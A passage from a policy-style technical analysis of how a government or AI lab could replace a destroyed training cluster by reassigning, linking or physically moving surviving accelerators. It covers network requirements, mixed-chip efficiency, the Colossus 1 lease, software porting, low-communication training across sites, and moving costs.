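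No scale-up group is close to the size of the reference case, so a very large run also depends on the scale-out network. Most Nvidia clusters use either InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard for ordinary data centers. InfiniBand sends data only when the receiver has room for it. Plain Ethernet drops data when a link is overloaded and then resends it. That delay is harmless for a web page but can stall thousands of chips in a training step. Versions of Ethernet for AI largely avoid this problem. Colossus 1 used Nvidia's version, Spectrum-X, and reached 95 percent data throughput with minimal loss, according to Peddie's *xAI supercomputer lights up*. Amazon has its own system, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, which spreads each message over many paths at once.

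Companies have trained large models on all three. For redirection, the choice of technology probably matters less than the bandwidth per chip and whether the upper levels of the network can carry traffic from every server at once.

### Good chips on a weak network

A company that builds a site only for inference has little reason to pay for a training network. A model often fits on one server or rack, and a larger one can be split across a few. The site mostly sends and receives text, apart from the occasional new version of the model. It may therefore have 50,000 high-end chips divided into several thousand groups with no fast links between them. Some owners install a training network anyway so that they can switch the site between inference and training, so a government could not tell from the chip count whether a site had one.

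Company server rooms are a worse prospect. A typical room might have ten servers with 80 chips in all, connected to the rest of the building by one or two ordinary Ethernet ports. If the chips were H100s, replacing the reference case would take 12,500 such rooms. Some companies also buy accelerators as plug-in cards, which have either no scale-up links or links only between pairs of cards, and engineers can't add more later.

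Operators can add a scale-out network to connect the servers. At a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, every chip needs a 400-gigabit network port, which usually means new cards, and some servers have no free slots for them. With 128-port switches, a three-level network that gives every chip its full bandwidth takes about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links. Most of the links are optical fiber, with a module at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The network needs between 350,000 and 600,000 modules, depending on whether each one serves two links or one. The racks also need space, power and cooling for the switches, and technicians have to run the fiber through a building that wasn't designed for it.

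No reliable public figure exists for how long an order of this size would take in late 2026. The lasers inside optical modules were in short supply in late 2025, and every new AI data center needs the same parts. A government that needs the equipment quickly would do better to take it from sites under construction, which would delay those sites.

Colossus 1 gives some idea of the labor involved. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI, the AI company that SpaceX later acquired, built the site from scratch in 122 days. Its first stage had 100,000 GPUs. The 122 days covered the whole data center, including the network, so a retrofit of the same size might take one to three months once the parts arrived. But xAI planned the site for this network from the start and had no working servers to shut down and open up.

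### Chips of different speeds

Even a well-connected site may have several kinds of chips. Organizations buy the newest hardware as they expand and keep their older chips to recover what they paid for them, according to *Tangram* (2026), a paper on planning training runs for mixed clusters. A government that combined chips from several owners would have a wider mix.

Suppose half the chips in a pool run 2.5 times as fast as the rest, about the gap in peak speed between a B300 and an H100. If a slow chip does 1 unit of work per second, the average capacity is (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75 units per chip. If every chip gets an equal share of each batch, the fast chips finish early and wait, so each chip averages 1 unit per second and the pool delivers 1 / 1.75, or 57 percent of its capacity. The fast half alone would deliver 2.5 / 3.5, or 71 percent, so switching the slow chips off would be better than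 splitting batches equally.

Giving faster chips a larger share of each batch recovers most of the time they would otherwise spend waiting for slower ones. If half the chips are 2.5 times as fast as the rest, and each fast chip gets 2.5 times as much of the batch as each slow one, the fast half does 71 percent of the work and all the chips finish together. In practice some waste remains, because the work doesn't divide perfectly and each chip needs enough memory for its share.

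Engineers have to know each chip's actual speed to set its share of the work. H100e is a poor guide because it counts only peak arithmetic, though Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

The conversion can be well off even for training. *MemX* (2026) describes a cluster with chips from two unnamed vendors whose peak speeds differed by a factor of only 1.17. The first vendor's chips trained Llama 2-7B, a small language model, about 1.9 times as fast as the second's because their software was more mature. Based on measured speed, the faster chips should have had 21 of the model's 32 layers. But they had only half as much memory as the others, and the split that fit in memory gave them just 8. The slower chips would then have had 24 layers instead of 11, so each step would have taken roughly twice as long as with the ideal split.

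If an error of this size applied to a redirected fleet, a government that thought it had gathered 1 million H100e might have little more than 600,000 in practice. It would learn this only by running the actual training program on the chips. Testing a small sample takes a few hours and is well worth doing before anyone signs an order for the rest.

Training one model on chips from different makers works on a small scale. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on GPUs from both makers, reaching up to 98 percent of the throughput of an Nvidia-only system. Their first method passed data between the two makes of chip through the host computers' memory. Their second, faster method let the chips send data to each other directly.

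*HetCCL* (2026) presents a communication library for chips from different makers and tests it on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With two servers of different makes, each step took 7.6 percent longer than with two Nvidia servers. Larger groups lost more efficiency. Four mixed servers had 56 percent more throughput than two Nvidia servers and 64 percent more than two servers from the other maker. If the group contained two servers of each make, perfect scaling would have given it about 95 percent more throughput than the Nvidia pair, so it reached 80 percent of the ideal. Going from four servers to eight added at most another 51 percent, compared with 100 percent under perfect scaling. Some of this loss may come from using more servers rather than from mixing makes.

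Other work studies how to divide a model among unequal chips. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) combines pipeline and data parallelism so that fast and slow GPUs can hold different numbers of layers or take different shares of the data. *Tangram* hides the differences between chips from existing planning software, which can then treat the cluster as uniform. Both suit a redirected fleet, where engineers would want identical chips within each tensor-parallel group but could allow for differences between groups.

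These experiments are encouraging, but they are much smaller than the reference case. The HetCCL tests used at most eight servers, while a B300 cluster of 1 million H100e has 50,000. With that many machines, some are always failing or running slowly, and the software has to distinguish faulty chips from those that are slow only because they are old.

### The dispute over Colossus 1

The best-known claim that mixing chips can make a training cluster inefficient concerns Colossus 1, the site that SpaceX leased to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. According to the article, the faster GB200s had to wait for the H100s at every step, so xAI got only 11 percent of the cluster's theoretical computing power. The analysis came from Mirae Asset Securities,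 a South Korean investment bank, in a note that YK Research's *SpaceX–Anthropic Colossus 1 Lease* (2026) dates to May 8.

The 11 percent figure covers all of xAI's roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, not just those in Colossus 1. It is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity used for the model's useful calculations, and it comes from an internal memo that a source described to The Information for *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most competitors struggled to get above 40 percent, but that 11 percent was terrible. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, blames poorly optimized software.

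Mixing chips could not have lowered utilization this much. An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and has the same peak arithmetic speed. Only the GB200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, were much faster. By Mirae's numbers, the site's capacity was 200,000 + (20,000 × 2.5) = 250,000 H100e. If every chip had taken an equal share of the work, the GB200s would have waited for the slower chips, and the site would have delivered 220,000 H100e, or 88 percent. Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 30,000 GB200s, which lowers the result to 84 percent. A cluster that would otherwise have reached 40 percent utilization would have fallen to about 34 or 35 percent. Leaving the GB200s out of the run would have avoided the waiting but removed 20 to 27 percent of the capacity.

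xAI has also used the site for training. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI pretrained Grok 3 there, on some 100,000 H100s. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster", for that model's reinforcement learning. Two months later, Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster in the world, excluding Google.

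Neither run proves that all three kinds of chips at the site could pretrain one model efficiently. The Grok 3 run apparently used only one type of chip, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores, needs much less coordination between chips than pretraining.

A later Bloomberg report, Ludlow's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (2026), gives a more convincing reason for SpaceX's change of plan. The company had wanted to train its most advanced models on three sites together, Ludlow reported, but people familiar with the matter said the connections between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than 10 miles away, were too slow. Aging network equipment and the mix of chips made the problem worse. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), based on the same report, made the much broader claim in its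 headline that SpaceX "couldn't make the data centre work for Grok".

The evidence suggests that Colossus 1 was a capable training cluster on its own but poorly suited to training jointly with newer, distant sites. SpaceX also had an ordinary reason to lease it, since its main training had moved to Colossus 2 and Anthropic was willing to pay well. A government looking for replacement chips should therefore not reject a site just because it has two or three generations of Nvidia hardware. It should first check the age and layout of the site's network.

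### Moving a training program to another maker's chips

If the destroyed cluster used Nvidia chips and the best available replacement is a set of TPU pods, the model's mathematics stays the same but much of the software around it changes. Researchers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX. On Nvidia chips, the framework relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and on a separate library that exchanges data between chips. TPUs use a compiler called XLA, which translates the whole program for the chip. Trainium chips use Neuron, a package with its own compiler and tools.

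Engineers may be able to get a basic version of the model running quickly if the new platform supports all the operations it uses, but making it run fast is harder. Large labs write their own kernels (short programs for the heaviest calculations) and tune them to one chip's memory and arithmetic units, so engineers have to rewrite them for the new hardware. Then they have to change how the model is divided among chips, because a layout for eight-GPU servers makes poor use of a TPU pod and because each chip holds a different amount of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, a Trainium2 has 96 GB and an Ironwood TPU has 192 GB.

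Resuming an interrupted run also requires its checkpoint in a form that the new program can load. The checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which are used to compute the next updates. Engineers have to split this data differently for the new layout.

The last job is to check that the new program trains the model the same way as the old one. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a small mistake in a kernel may show no effect until thousands of steps later. The usual test is to run both versions from the same checkpoint on the same data and compare their prediction errors, which requires some surviving chips of the old type. Such faults are hard to find even in mature systems. In September 2025, Anthropic traced several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models partly to a bug in the TPU compiler. Coding agents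 can speed up the rewriting, but they can't shorten the comparison runs much.

How long this takes depends mainly on which chips the lab has used before. Anthropic already uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, so it has most of the necessary code and might move a run in days or weeks. A lab that has only trained on Nvidia hardware would probably need months to reach good efficiency on TPUs, so Google's large stock of them would be of little use to it in the first weeks after an attack. AMD's GPUs would be easier for such a lab to adopt, because PyTorch runs on them with fewer changes. The simplest remedy is for a lab to keep a working version of its training program for a second type of chip and test it regularly, though this would take some of its engineers' time.

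### Which fleets are fit for a large run

The table ranks fleets by how well they could take over, within a few weeks, a large training run that had used Nvidia chips. For a program that already works on TPUs, Google's pods would move to the top or close to it.

| Rank | Fleet | Main obstacle | Likely use at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another training cluster with the same type of chip | Someone else is training on it | The full run, at a speed set by the cluster's size |
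| 2 | A training cluster with two or three Nvidia generations | Uneven speeds and older network equipment | The full run, with some loss |
| 3 | A large inference site with 72-GPU racks | The network between racks may be weak | Large runs if the network allows, otherwise reinforcement learning |
| 4 | TPU pods or Trainium clusters | Software | Large runs after porting |
| 5 | An inference site with eight-GPU servers and ordinary Ethernet | It needs a new scale-out network | Experiments and data generation |
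| 6 | Company server rooms and plug-in cards | Few chips in each place and weak links at every level | Small experiments |

The middle of the ranking is uncertain. A Trainium cluster would rank above most inference sites for a lab that has trained on Trainium before. The third and fifth fleets could swap places if the third had poor links between racks and the fifth had a full training network, so inspecting the cabling would be more informative than knowing the chips' model number.

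The fleets low in the ranking are still useful for research. A site with 100,000 chips in well-connected groups of 1,000 can't train one enormous model, but it can run 100 medium-sized experiments at once. Testing finished models and generating synthetic training data require almost no communication between servers. A developer could move all this work to weaker sites and keep its best-connected chips for the main run.

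Reinforcement learning offers the largest saving of this kind. Much of the computing goes into rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks such as writing a program or proving a theorem. Each attempt is inference, so a single server or rack can produce it and send back a short record. The chips that update the model need a strong network, but the servers that produce the rollouts need only a fresh copy of the parameters from time to time. For the model of 320 billion parameters, that copy is 320 GB in 8-bit form and takes about 26 seconds to send over an ordinary server link of 100 gigabits a second. If the server refreshes it every ten minutes, the transfers take up about 4 percent of the time. Some attempts will come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which makes them a little less useful for training.

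For Grok 4, xAI did reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining. If half the lost cluster's computing was going into rollouts, the owner would need only 500,000 well-connected H100e to resume at the old pace. The other 500,000 could be at inference sites, using the networks already there.

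## Reassigning accelerators without moving them

The third premise is that engineers can put surviving chips to work within weeks. The fastest way is to reassign the accelerators in place, giving them a new user and task but leaving them in their racks, on the same power, cooling and network. A well-prepared lab could probably do this in about two weeks at a site that already trains large models, but it might take two months at an unfamiliar site with many tenants.

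### From choosing a site to the first training step

The first step is to find a site with the right chips and a good enough network. A government with an up-to-date register could draw up a shortlist in a day. Without a register, engineers would have to ask owners for network diagrams and test the links between racks, which might take a week.

The current users then have to stop. A training job can save a checkpoint and exit within minutes. Amazon rents "spot" servers at a discount on the condition that it can take them back with two minutes' warning. An inference service can finish its open requests almost as quickly, but its customers need a replacement service. In May 2026, xAI gave customers about ten days' notice that it would retire eight Grok models (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). One customer complained of having just spent time and money switching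 to one of them.

Tenants' data can be harder to remove than their jobs. A site with 100,000 H100s might have 12,500 servers, each with 30 terabytes of local disk. If the disks were full, copying everything out of the building at 1 terabit per second would take 35 days. Much of the data would be temporary copies, so tenants would need to save only what they can't recreate. If any data were in dispute, technicians could remove the disks holding it, seal them and install new ones.

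Next, the operator has to wipe and recheck the machines. Many data center disks encrypt everything, so deleting the key makes their contents unreadable in seconds. Firmware, the low-level software built into each server's components, needs more care because a previous user or an intruder may have altered it. Before loading its most valuable model, a lab would want to reinstall the firmware from a trusted copy, then run heavy test calculations for a day or so to find weak chips. This might take two days at a site with uniform hardware and good records, and a week at one with mixed hardware.

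Copying the new user's software onto the servers takes hours at most. Connecting it to the site's storage, security controls and job scheduler (the program that assigns work to servers) takes longer. A lab that already rents from the same cloud might need two days, while one new to that cloud might need ten. Both estimates are for a lab that has already trained on that type of chip.

Copying the model and its training data to the reassigned accelerators is usually quick. A full checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 14 terabytes. That takes less than two minutes to transfer at 1 terabit per second and about three hours at 10 gigabits per second. A text dataset of 50 trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes 27 minutes on the faster link and 44 hours on the slower one, and training can start before all of it arrives. A 10-petabyte video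 dataset, however, would take three months on the slower link.

Testing at scale is probably the longest step. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 400,000 B300s would have one every seven or eight minutes, so the software has to work around failed machines without restarting the whole job each time. Engineers would normally test on 1,000 chips, then 10,000, then 100,000, fixing bad cables and slow servers as they went. Five days might be enough at a site that has already run very large jobs, but three weeks is a reasonable guess for one that hasn't.

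Finally, the lab loads the checkpoint, resumes training and spends a day or two checking that the model's prediction errors continue the old trend. The table adds up these estimates.

| Step | Prepared lab, familiar site | Unfamiliar site, many tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and inspect the site | 1 day | 7 days |
| End or pause current jobs | 1 day | 10 days |
| Wipe and recheck machines | 2 days | 7 days |
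| Install software | 2 days | 10 days |
| Bring in data and checkpoint | 1 day | 3 days |
| Test at scale | 5 days | 21 days |
| Resume and compare | 1 day | 2 days |
| Total, one after another | 13 days | 60 days |

Some steps can overlap, such as transferring the data while technicians check the machines. But a single network fault that is hard to fix could use up all the time saved.

### If the saved model is gone

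How much of the old run survives depends on the newest checkpoint outside the destroyed buildings. Labs save checkpoints often, but the fastest place to save them is on nearby disks, which an attack would also destroy. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another region every day takes an average of 1.3 gigabits per second, and sending one every hour takes 31. A large lab can easily afford either. Security is a better reason to keep few copies, because each one gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Encryption reduces that risk, but the lab can only use an encrypted checkpoint if the keys also survive outside the destroyed buildings.

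The lab can recover most of its progress even if only the parameters survive, perhaps in a copy that another site was using to evaluate the model. In that case, it loses the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. With common settings, these mostly reflect the last few dozen to few thousand steps, so engineers can rebuild them by resuming training with small updates. This might take hours or a day.

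If the only copy of the run's saved progress was in the destroyed cluster, the lab has to start again. Suppose the run was 60 days old and had 100 days left. A replacement as fast as the old cluster would need 160 days to finish instead of 100, and one at half the speed would need 320 days instead of 200. If the lab kept its code and records elsewhere, the second attempt might go a little better, since the lab would know which settings had caused trouble.

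The lab would also still have its last finished model, because its inference fleet runs copies of that model. The lab could train it further, which would produce something useful sooner but possibly not as good as what the lab lost. Or it could start training a smaller model that suits the chips it now has.

### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

The best real test of reassignment in place is Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic announced at its developer conference on May 6, 2026 that it would use all of the site's capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the company would get access to over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts "within the month". It also says the chips would improve capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max,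 its paid plans for individuals, which is inference work.

No public source gives the exact day Anthropic started using the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives June 1, but this is an assumption based on Anthropic's promise, and the true date was probably earlier. Before the deal grew to include Colossus 2, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" in the next few days, according to Techopedia. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, described capacity as ramping up in May and June at a reduced fee, with the full fee of $1.25 billion a month to follow. By then the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites.

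SpaceX's revenue is evidence that the handover started early. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud agreements signed in the second quarter brought in $1.6 billion before the quarter ended on June 30, and Bavto (2026) attributes this to new contracts at Colossus 1 and 2. Two months of Anthropic's full fee would have been $2.5 billion. The $1.6 billion is too much for a handover that had barely begun, but it can't be used to calculate how many chips Anthropic had on a given date, because some of it may have come from other customers and the size of Anthropic's discount is unknown. Anthropic probably started serving users from Colossus 1 within a week or two of the announcement and had most of the capacity by the end of June.

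The handover may have taken longer than these dates suggest, because preparations could have started before the announcement. Willison reports that Musk said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before. Nobody has said when the engineers began work.

SpaceX's other deals had different schedules. In *SpaceX*, the investment newsletter robonomics quotes the company's disclosure of a contract it signed with Google on June 5.

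| Customer | Deal | Chips | Start of service or full payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announced May 6 | Over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, later about 325,000 at two sites | Ramp in May and June, then full fee |
| Google | Signed June 5 | About 110,000 GPUs | Ramp through September, full fee from October |
| Reflection AI | Reported June 23 | Nvidia GB300s, number not given | Payments from July 1 |

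Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026) gives the Reflection AI dates. Google's ramp-up took almost four months, possibly because SpaceX was still installing chips at Colossus 2, so it is weak evidence that reassigning working chips takes that long.

Colossus 1 was an unusually easy site to hand over. SpaceX wanted the deal and no longer needed the site for its main training. The only tenant was SpaceX's own AI business, so nobody had to negotiate with hundreds of cloud customers or sort out their data. The buildings, power and network were intact. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, so it didn't have to rewrite its software for a new kind of chip.

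The work was also easier than starting a large training run, because an inference service can use each group of servers as soon as it is ready and can tolerate a few faulty ones. A large training run needs nearly all of its chips working together from the start. The lease is therefore good evidence that a lab can take over a very large site and install its software within weeks, but little evidence of how long the lab would need to start a training run on 200,000 chips. The network had carried large jobs before, since xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the site's GPUs in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

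Getting the chips back could take longer than handing them over did. After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ludlow's Bloomberg report, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX might need to reclaim the capacity if computing became extremely scarce. Even then, the contract's notice period alone would be longer than the slow case in the table of steps. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX was still renting computing power to both companies in late November.

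### Joining several sites for one run

Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100e, so even a perfect handover would replace little more than a quarter of the reference case. To get closer to the old speed, the lab would have to take over another cluster of similar size or train one model across several smaller sites.

The natural way to divide the work is data parallelism, with at least one full copy of the model at each site. The sites then have to add up their gradients. In the standard method, each site splits its gradients into N pieces, where N is the number of sites. It sends N − 1 pieces while the sites compute the sums, and another N − 1 while they share the results. If the gradients have total size S and each site can send data at rate B, the exchange takes

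t = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

For two sites, the first factor is 1. A model with 1 trillion parameters has 2 terabytes (16 terabits) of gradients at 2 bytes each, so the exchange takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second. With five sites, the factor is 1.6 and the exchange takes about 26 seconds. It never takes more than 32 seconds, however many sites join.

A 16-second gradient exchange can take much longer than the training step it follows. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations for a batch of 100 million tokens. A million H100e, each doing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish that batch in 1.5 seconds. Two sites that exchanged gradients after every such step would spend more than 90 percent of their time waiting.

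If the chips exchange updates only every 100 steps, they wait 16 seconds for every 150 seconds of work. The table shows the share of time they would spend computing if they stopped work during each exchange.

| Link between the two sites | Time per exchange | Exchange every step | Exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 s | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 s | 48% | 99% |
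| 1 terabit per second | 16 s | 9% | 90% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 s | 1% | 48% |

So exchanging every 100 steps allows the same efficiency on a link with a hundredth of the capacity. Engineers can improve on the efficiencies in the table by sending gradients in fewer bits or by continuing to compute during the exchange. A bigger dense model doesn't change the percentages, because its gradients and its arithmetic grow in proportion. A mixture-of-experts model does worse, as it does on a slow network inside one site.

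Distance matters much less than capacity. Light travels through 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 10 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a 16-second exchange. Latency is therefore a somewhat doubtful explanation for the failure of SpaceX's plan to join Colossus 1 to two other campuses, though accounts of the plan cite it, since light covers the 10 miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Old network equipment or too little capacity is a more likely cause, and both can be fixed with money and time. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX decided that renting out the site was worth more than fixing the connection.

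### Training with fewer exchanges

If two sites simply skipped 99 of every 100 exchanges, their copies of the model would drift apart. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a solution called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their total parameter changes and apply the average to a shared model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every site starts the next round from that model. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged updates every 500 steps, and the result was about as good as with an exchange at every step. The largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

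The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing. In 2025, DeepMind researchers tested DiLoCo on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it continued to work well as models grew.

The large AI companies have mostly taken the more expensive approach of building fast links between data centers and exchanging gradients at every step. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes training this way on several pods, each with 8,960 TPU v5p chips (about 4,000 H100e), in more than one data center. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, and Google attributed most of the loss to hardware failures and recovery from them. Ontiveros and colleagues called Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". OpenAI also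 said in 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, but gave no figures for scale or efficiency.

In a more direct measurement published in 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and reached 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Late that year, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its large AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same job. Such links take a long time to plan, but a government could use existing ones immediately.

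The main public results from 2026 used much slower connections. Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using a form of DiLoCo in which a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. A separate project trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B over the ordinary internet. About 20 participants at a time contributed eight Nvidia B200s each, and the chips were computing about 94 percent of the time.

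These runs show that training across distant sites works, but all the published runs used far fewer chips than the reference case. Nvidia's test used less than 1 percent as many, and Covenant-72B used roughly 400 H100e. Labs publish little about their newest models, so they may have done much larger runs in private. The percentages also don't reflect that the model may learn slightly less from each token when sites exchange updates less often, so the lab has to train for longer to reach the same quality.

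### Which sites could replace the reference cluster

The next table estimates what a lab would get by training the same trillion-parameter model on the five sites described earlier, four Meta sites and CoreWeave's Denton site. It assumes that each site can train well on its own and that the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, each over a 1-terabit link. Faster sites take a larger share of the data.

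| Sites | Total H100e | Time lost to exchanges | Effective H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton alone | 250,000 | None | 250,000 |
| Denton and Temple | 460,000 | 5% | 440,000 |
| Meta's four sites | 780,000 | 11% | 690,000 |
| All five | 1,030,000 | 15% | 880,000 |

Meta's four sites are probably the best group to start with. One company owns them all, so the lab would deal with one set of engineers, and Meta presumably already has fiber between them. Denton and Temple are only about 240 kilometers apart, but that short distance is only a small advantage if the links are good.

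The figures depend heavily on the exchange schedule. If the five sites had to exchange gradients at every step over the same links, they would spend about 95 percent of the time waiting and train more slowly than Denton alone. Keeping the loss to about 10 percent would require more than 100 terabits per second at each site, which would take several pairs of fibers at full capacity, new equipment at both ends, and amplifiers along the way. A site without such a link might wait months for one.

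Low-communication training is therefore the realistic choice for sites that nobody planned to link. If it needed 10 percent more data to reach the same quality, the five sites together would be worth about 800,000 H100e, still more than three times as much as the largest site alone. The lab could resume the run at the first site to pass its tests and add the others as engineers finished their links.

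## Moving accelerators to a new site

A lab that reassigns accelerators in place has to use each site's existing network, and its training run may be spread over several states. Moving the accelerators to a new site can combine scattered chips into one well-connected cluster. In the reference case, packing, trucking and reinstalling the chips might take one to two months and cost less than 1 percent of the value of new hardware. But preparing a building with roughly a gigawatt of power and enough cooling usually takes much longer than the move.

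### From shutdown to burn-in

A move begins like reassignment in place. The users leave and the owner wipes the disks. Technicians then label and unplug the cables. An eight-GPU H100 server has eight links to the training network, plus others for storage, management and power. A wrong label can cause hours of delay at the new site.

Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks are cooled by a mixture of water and glycol, which technicians also have to manage during a move. Lenovo, which sells a version called the GB300 NVL72, specifies that an idle rack must stay above 10°C while it contains this coolant, so a winter move might need heated trucks. Lenovo ships its racks with pressurized nitrogen instead, and in that state they can withstand −40°C. Draining the coolant takes special equipment. Lenovo's *Remove compute tray* lists a coolant drain kit, a nitrogen cylinder, a lift and a spill kit among the tools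 for removing a single tray (one of the 18 flat computers in a rack). A site that normally drains one tray at a time is unlikely to have enough of these to drain hundreds of racks at once.

The crew can either take servers out of their racks and put them on pallets, or roll whole racks onto the truck. Moving whole racks saves a lot of work if they fit through the building. In its general rules for moving a loaded rack, IBM asks for doorways at least 2.03 meters high and ramps no steeper than 10 degrees. The 72-GPU racks are between 2.2 and 2.5 meters tall, so a doorway at IBM's minimum height would be too low.

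The new site needs a floor strong enough to hold the racks, and electricians have to connect each rack to a suitable supply. Liquid-cooled racks also need pipes, fresh coolant and a leak test. Technicians then rebuild the network, often with new cables because the old ones were sized for the previous room. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* limits InfiniBand cables to 50 meters in the company's standard design for H100 clusters. Nvidia recommends four servers per rack, which need about 41 kilowatts. If the room can supply only a quarter of that to each rack, each rack holds one server, the cluster spreads over four times as many racks, and some connections may exceed the 50-meter limit.

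The last step is burn-in, a heavy test run like the one engineers would do before reassigning chips in place. A truck ride can loosen connectors or crack solder joints, and the damage may not show until the chips are hot. One weak machine matters more in a training cluster than in most data centers. Meta (2024) describes hosts that are only a bit slow as "extremely damaging" to a training job. The new site therefore needs spare parts before the first truck arrives. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2 percent of the order, or about 2,000 compute trays for the reference case.

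### Air-cooled servers and liquid-cooled racks

The reference case could use older eight-GPU servers or newer 72-GPU racks. The server figures below come from NVIDIA. The rack figures come from the server maker HPE, except for the split between liquid and air cooling, which comes from Lenovo.

| | Eight-GPU H100 server | 72-GPU GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 130 kg | About 1,500 kg with coolant |
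| Power | Up to 10.2 kW | 132 kW, with peaks of about 155 kW |
| Cooling | Air | About 90% liquid, 10% air |
| Computing | 8 H100e | 180 H100e |
| Units in the reference case | 125,000 | 5,600 |
| Total weight | 16,300 tonnes | 8,400 tonnes |
| Total power | 1,275 MW | 740 MW |

The racks are better to move because they weigh half as much as the H100 servers and use little more than half the power for the same computing. The difference in power matters more than the difference in weight. With switches, storage and other equipment in the same proportions as in Nvidia's design, the H100 servers would need about 1.4 gigawatts in total, so a building that could power the destroyed cluster might not be able to power an equal number of H100e in older chips.

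But the racks need a much more specialized building. Each one needs a steady 59 to 177 liters of coolant a minute, depending on the coolant's temperature. A cooling distribution unit, which transfers heat from the racks' coolant to the building's own water, can serve at most eight racks, so the reference case needs about 700 units. The building must then remove the heat, usually through cooling towers or chillers. HPE recommends wiring each rack for 192 kilowatts to allow for peaks. By contrast, H100 servers can go into any room with enough power and cold air, although few older rooms can handle 41 kilowatts per rack.

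### Freight, labor and cost

The next table estimates the work of moving the reference case into a ready building. The weights are the manufacturers' figures, but the loading, labor and prices are assumptions, and the hours per unit are rough guesses. Each truck can carry 18 tonnes. The network has three links per chip, as in the earlier 100,000-chip example.

| | H100 servers | 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|
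| Units per truck | 40, in one layer | 10 |
| Truckloads | 3,125 | 560 |
| Removal, packing and installation | 8 worker-hours each | 100 worker-hours each |
| Network cabling, 10 minutes per link | 500,000 worker-hours | 200,000 worker-hours |
| Total labor | 1.5 million worker-hours | 760,000 worker-hours |
| Time with 3,000 workers, 8 hours a day | 63 days | 32 days |
| Labor at $150 an hour | $225 million | $114 million |
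| Trucks at $5,000 a load | $16 million | $3 million |

Even the servers would need only about 50 truckloads a day, and crews could halve that by stacking the boxes two high, since 40 packed servers weigh less than 8 tonnes. Skilled workers are harder to find than trucks, because most people who know how to install these machines are already building data centers. Hiring 3,000 of them for a month or two would delay other sites.

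The move is cheap compared with the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's newest large site, with 536,000 H100e, has a capital cost of $17.8 billion including the building, or about $33 billion per million H100e. The move would cost 0.7 percent of that value for H100 servers and 0.4 percent for the newer racks. Used H100s are worth less than new chips, but even at a third of the price, moving them would cost only about 2 percent of their value.

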